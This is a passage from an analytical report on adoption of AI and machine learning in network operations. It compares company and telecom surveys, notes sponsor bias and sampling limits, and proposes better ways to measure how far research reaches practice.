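The searches required terms such as "drive test", "real world" or "measurement", which should have favoured practical work. But the review excluded conference papers, preprints and industry reports, so it could not include the papers on Puffer and BiAn, which both appeared at conferences. One reviewer screened and classified the studies, with colleagues checking doubtful cases, and nobody measured how often a second reviewer would have agreed. The count also records how researchers tested a method when they published it, so it misses methods that operators adopted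 later.

Comparable counts are scarce. Kabeer and colleagues compared their review with nine related ones and judged that only one had also sorted studies by how close they came to operational use.

### What company network staff report

Surveys of network staff suggest that AI is already common. *AI-Driven NetOps* (McGillicuddy, 2026) reports the results of a November 2025 survey by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a market-research firm. EMA surveyed 458 IT professionals in North America and Europe who worked directly with network-management tools. Their companies had at least 1,000 employees and were most often in manufacturing, finance or retail, so the respondents mainly ran networks for their own staff and sites. EMA prepared the report for a sponsor, and Broadcom, which sells network-monitoring software, distributes it.

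| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| AI features from network vendors | 59% use them in day-to-day operations, 29% are introducing them, 12% are testing or researching them |
| Trust in the AI's insights | 31% complete, 64% partial, 4% some or complete distrust |
| False or mistaken insights | 17% very often, 30% somewhat often, 29% somewhat rarely, 24% very rarely |
| Success with AI in network management | 35% complete, 56% partial, 9% less than that |
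| Automated action without human involvement | 48% want it extensively, 50% for low-risk operations only, 2% not at all |

The answers about vendors' AI features add up to 100%, and none of them is "we have no plans to use these". Either EMA did not offer that answer or it surveyed only people whose companies were already interested. The 59% is therefore the share of users among companies that are at least considering such features. If only half of all similar companies were at least considering them, the share of users among all similar companies would be about 30%.

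Nearly half of the respondents saw the AI make mistakes somewhat or very often, yet 91% reported at least partial success. McGillicuddy found that successful respondents reported frequent errors nearly as often as infrequent ones, and suggests that the best organisations may be good at catching the AI's mistakes. This explanation is plausible for tools that only make suggestions. But the survey did not define "success", so some respondents may have meant that they had installed the product on time.

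EMA asked how far companies were "ready" to let AI act without people, but the possible answers began with "We want to do this". The 48% therefore measures how many companies want closed-loop use, not how many have the safeguards for it or have allowed it.

EMA also interviewed five IT professionals, and one of them illustrates the difference between buying an AI product and relying on it. The interviewee, a network tools architect at a large American retailer, said the company was moving 40,000 sites to a new vendor partly because the vendor's AI was better. The architect used AI every day and found it "constantly failing". The architect said, "I would not ask AI to decide on a config change," but thought AI could usefully check the network before and after such a change. The retailer's own records, which contained more than 200,000 duplicate network addresses, were part of the problem.

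Respondents could name more than one obstacle. Among business obstacles, 46% named security or compliance risk, 39% budget, 29% slow or complex introduction, and 28% cultural resistance or lack of trust. The leading technical obstacles were data problems (32%), network complexity (30%), and a limited ability to verify the AI's results (27%). Malik, writing about Azure, ranked trust as the hardest barrier. For these respondents it was one of several, although some of their concern about security may also be distrust, because an AI's mistake can leave a company open to attack.

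Almost a third of respondents said malicious activity, such as hackers poisoning their data, was making their AI tools less effective. Such attacks on network-management data are probably much rarer than that, so some respondents may have ticked whatever sounded plausible.

### Engineers and executives

Executives were more enthusiastic than the people who work with the tools. In the EMA survey, 78% of IT executives said AI features strongly influenced their choice of vendor, compared with 59% of all respondents. Executives also reported more success than most other groups, and they accounted for much of the hope that AI would let companies drop some of their other tools. Engineers and architects noticed mistakes more often, and technical staff were more likely to complain of poor-quality AI. McGillicuddy suspects senior managers are missing this problem.

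Members of network engineering teams were especially aware of errors, yet they trusted the AI more than IT architects and security staff did. They were also more open than security staff to letting it act without approval. People who use a tool every day may learn which of its answers to ignore, and so trust the rest. For most of these differences, the report gives the direction but not the size.

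Executives' enthusiasm can skew surveys that ask only executives. Extreme Networks' *State of AI for Networking 2026* is based on a survey of 200 technology executives, of whom 79% said their organisation had deployed AI agents, 90% reported a positive return from AI in networking, and 63% reported returns within a quarter or less. Extreme Networks sells network equipment and management software with AI features, so it benefits from such results. The word "agent" can also cover anything from a chatbot that looks up a device's status to a program that changes routes without approval.

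### Telecom carriers and TM Forum's autonomy levels

Telecom carriers often describe their progress on TM Forum's scale of autonomy, which runs from 0 to 5:

| Level | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Helps staff to monitor the network, while they do all the work |
| 1 | Assisted | Carries out repetitive tasks that staff have set up |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Runs closed loops for some parts of the network under known conditions |
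| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Notices changing conditions and adjusts particular parts of the network to them |
| 4 | High autonomy | Predicts problems and makes decisions across several parts of the network |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Runs all services in all parts of the network throughout their lifetime |

The levels describe how much work software does, whether or not it uses machine learning. A script that backs up every router at night, for example, belongs at level 1. A carrier may also be at level 4 for saving energy and at level 1 for repairing faults, so a single number for the whole company doesn't show how much automation varies between tasks. Operators usually assign these ratings to themselves.

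In NVIDIA's *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom*, 88% of organisations place themselves at autonomy levels 1 to 3. Those levels range from simple scripts to software that adapts to changing conditions, so the figure mainly shows that few organisations consider their networks highly autonomous. Similarly, only 6% of carriers in the IBM survey reported a highly autonomous network.

NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run much of the world's AI, surveyed 1,038 people from September to November 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence drives autonomous networks, customer service gains*. Half of all respondents named autonomous networks as a top use of AI for return on investment, but only about a quarter of the responses came from telecom operators. Fierce Network's *Nvidia sees surge in AI-driven network automation adoption* asked whether operators had finally overcome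 their fear of using AI to run networks and answered, "It seems so, at least in some regions." The survey can't settle that question because most respondents did not work for operators.

For *Telco AI Readiness Index* (2026), Yigit, Attwood and Gabriel's firm, Analysys Mason, surveyed only operators and asked about each task separately. The sample was 50 large carriers worldwide, surveyed between March and May 2026. The table shows some of the answers for the radio network, which connects phones, and the core network, which links the radio sites to each other and to the Internet.

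| Task | Already use AI | Plan to within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Saving energy in the radio network | 30% | 48% |
| Designing and planning the core network | 24% | 30% |
| Security of the core network | 20% | 68% |
| Optimising the core network | 8% | 52% |
| Optimising the radio network | 2% | 62% |
| Automatically deploying and maintaining the core network | 0% | 56% |

The carriers had made most progress where a mistake does limited harm or where a person can review the result, as in planning. Only one of the 50 used AI to optimise its radio network, although this is a popular subject of research. Many deployments covered only part of a task. With just 50 carriers, the percentages are rough. The true share using AI to save energy could be between about 18% and 45%, and if none of the 50 used AI for a given task, the true share could still be as high as about 6%.

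The plans for the next two years are weaker evidence than the figures for current use. Yigit and colleagues write that most operators lack the technology and organisation to carry them out. Preparing data for AI models was the weakest area, with 62% of carriers rating themselves 1 or 2 out of 5. Analysys Mason did the study with Dell, which sells servers for AI, and the report advises carriers to invest more. Dell had no obvious reason to want the figures for current use to be low, which makes them more believable.

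Other industry surveys also suggest that carriers use AI most outside their networks. Advanced Television's *Telcos missing opportunity to improve networks using AI* (2026) describes a World Broadband Association survey of more than 340 telecom professionals. In that survey, 42% of operators used AI most extensively for customer service and cybersecurity, while 41% of respondents expected network improvements to become the leading use within two years. Le Maistre's *Telcos optimistic about AI revenue potential but urge agentic AI caution* (2026) reports that 57.5% of the 260 people in a sponsored survey by the trade outlet TelecomTV said the industry had not properly addressed the complexities of using AI agents in telecom networks. In a survey by the IT services company HCLTech, only 25% of operators were ready to expand their use of AI (de Looper, 2026, *Telecom AI Gap*).

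### A survey that did not ask about AI

GÉANT surveyed network operations centres about their tools in 2023 but didn't ask about AI or machine learning. For almost every function, respondents rated tools from a list and could add others. The list included every tool that at least two respondents had named or rated in 2019. The responses show which products staff used, as reported by people with no particular reason to mention AI.

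None of the 64 centres described any of its tools as learned. The most popular monitoring tool was Grafana, which draws charts, and the most popular automation tool was Ansible, which carries out instructions that engineers write. Of those who answered, 49% used no special product to mitigate attacks that flood a network with traffic, and relied instead on simple measures such as discarding all traffic to the address under attack. One centre used no software to manage its problems and relied only on "human awareness and diligence".

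A few of the tools that respondents added may contain learned features, including Cisco DNA, Kentik and Juniper Mist, which its maker promotes as AI-driven. The answers do not show whether anyone had turned those features on. The survey therefore shows only that learned tools were not prominent enough for staff to name them as such, not that these centres used no machine learning. It also predates most of the language-model tools now on the market.

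### Why the figures disagree

The surveys' headline figures range from 0% to 88%, but they come from different people answering different questions.

| Source | Who answered | Who paid or took part | What the headline figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGillicuddy | 458 IT staff and managers at large companies | An unnamed sponsor | Day-to-day use of any AI feature from a network vendor (59%) |
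| Extreme Networks | 200 technology executives | A seller of network equipment | Having deployed AI agents (79%) |
| NVIDIA | 1,038 people in telecoms, about a quarter of them at operators | A seller of AI chips | Reported autonomy at levels 1 to 3, with or without learning (88%) |
| Yigit and colleagues | Senior staff at 50 large carriers | Analysys Mason with Dell | Use of AI for one particular task (0% to 30%) |
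| Le Maistre | 260 people in the telecom industry | Sponsors of a trade outlet | An opinion about agents, not their use (57.5%) |
| GÉANT | 64 network operations centres, mostly academic | An association of research networks | Named products, with no question about AI |

Sampling error explains little of this. With 458 randomly chosen respondents, a percentage would be accurate to within about five points. More respondents would not correct for a sample that includes only interested companies, or for a question that does not distinguish a chatbot from a routing controller.

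The surveys also differ in whether they count people or organisations. McGillicuddy reports individual staff members' answers as a share of companies, so two colleagues could count as two companies. GÉANT received 84 responses but kept only the most complete one from nearly every institution, which is one reason its total is so small.

Sponsors can influence a survey without falsifying anything, because they help choose the questions. A company that sells AI will naturally ask about benefits and budgets. It may also ask whether operators are "using or assessing" a technology, as NVIDIA did for generative AI, and so count an operator that depends on the technology together with one that has only booked a demonstration.

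### Buying an AI feature is not adopting research

Even if the 59% figure were accurate, it would not show that operators had adopted the methods in academic papers. A monitoring product may be labelled "AI" because it sets its alarm thresholds from last month's traffic, which engineers have long done with ordinary statistics, or because it has a chatbot that searches the manual. In the EMA survey, 75% of those with a budget for AI in network management planned to spend some of it on general-purpose AI tools. These can all be learned tools, but none of them needs a published method for congestion control or traffic classification.

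Companies also buy products for other reasons. A retailer that replaces its old switches may get an AI feature as part of the licence and never use it. Buyers may also use academic work without anyone being able to count it, because a vendor's engineers can take an idea from a paper and never mention the source.

A high survey figure and a literature count of zero can therefore both be correct. Suppose three vendors build a learned alarm filter into monitoring software that 6,000 of 10,000 companies use. Then 60% of the companies have a learned tool, even if none of that year's papers has led to anything in a working network. An analyst has to count operators to find out how many use machine learning, but has to trace what happened to the papers to find out how much research reaches practice.

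### How to measure adoption properly

A better survey would draw its sample from a full list of operators, such as a regulator's register, and would include those with no interest in AI. It would put its questions to the engineers who run the tools and ask about one task at a time:

1. Which product or program performs this task, and does its behaviour come from a model fitted to data?
2. Does it only record its outputs, make recommendations, or act without approval?
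3. What share of the traffic, devices or incidents does it handle?
4. What takes over when it fails?
5. Which learned tools have you switched off, and why?

The question about tools operators have switched off matters because current surveys mostly reach people whose projects are still running. Analysts could compare some of the answers with the tools' logs, which would show whether a feature was active and how often staff overruled it.

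The results should give the share of traffic as well as the share of operators. If one of a country's ten carriers uses a learned controller and handles 60% of the country's traffic, the share is 10% by operators but 60% by traffic. Measuring rare kinds of use would also require a fairly large sample. If none of 300 randomly chosen operators had an unrestricted learned controller, analysts could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all operators did.

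Someone could ask the designers of every learned controller published at the main networking conferences in one year whether any operator runs it five years after publication. Operators would then have to confirm the answers, because researchers may count a short trial as adoption.

European regulators could also require operators to state, in the reports they already file on large outages, whether a learned tool was involved. If a survey showed how widely operators use such tools, regulators could then begin to compare how often networks fail with and without them.
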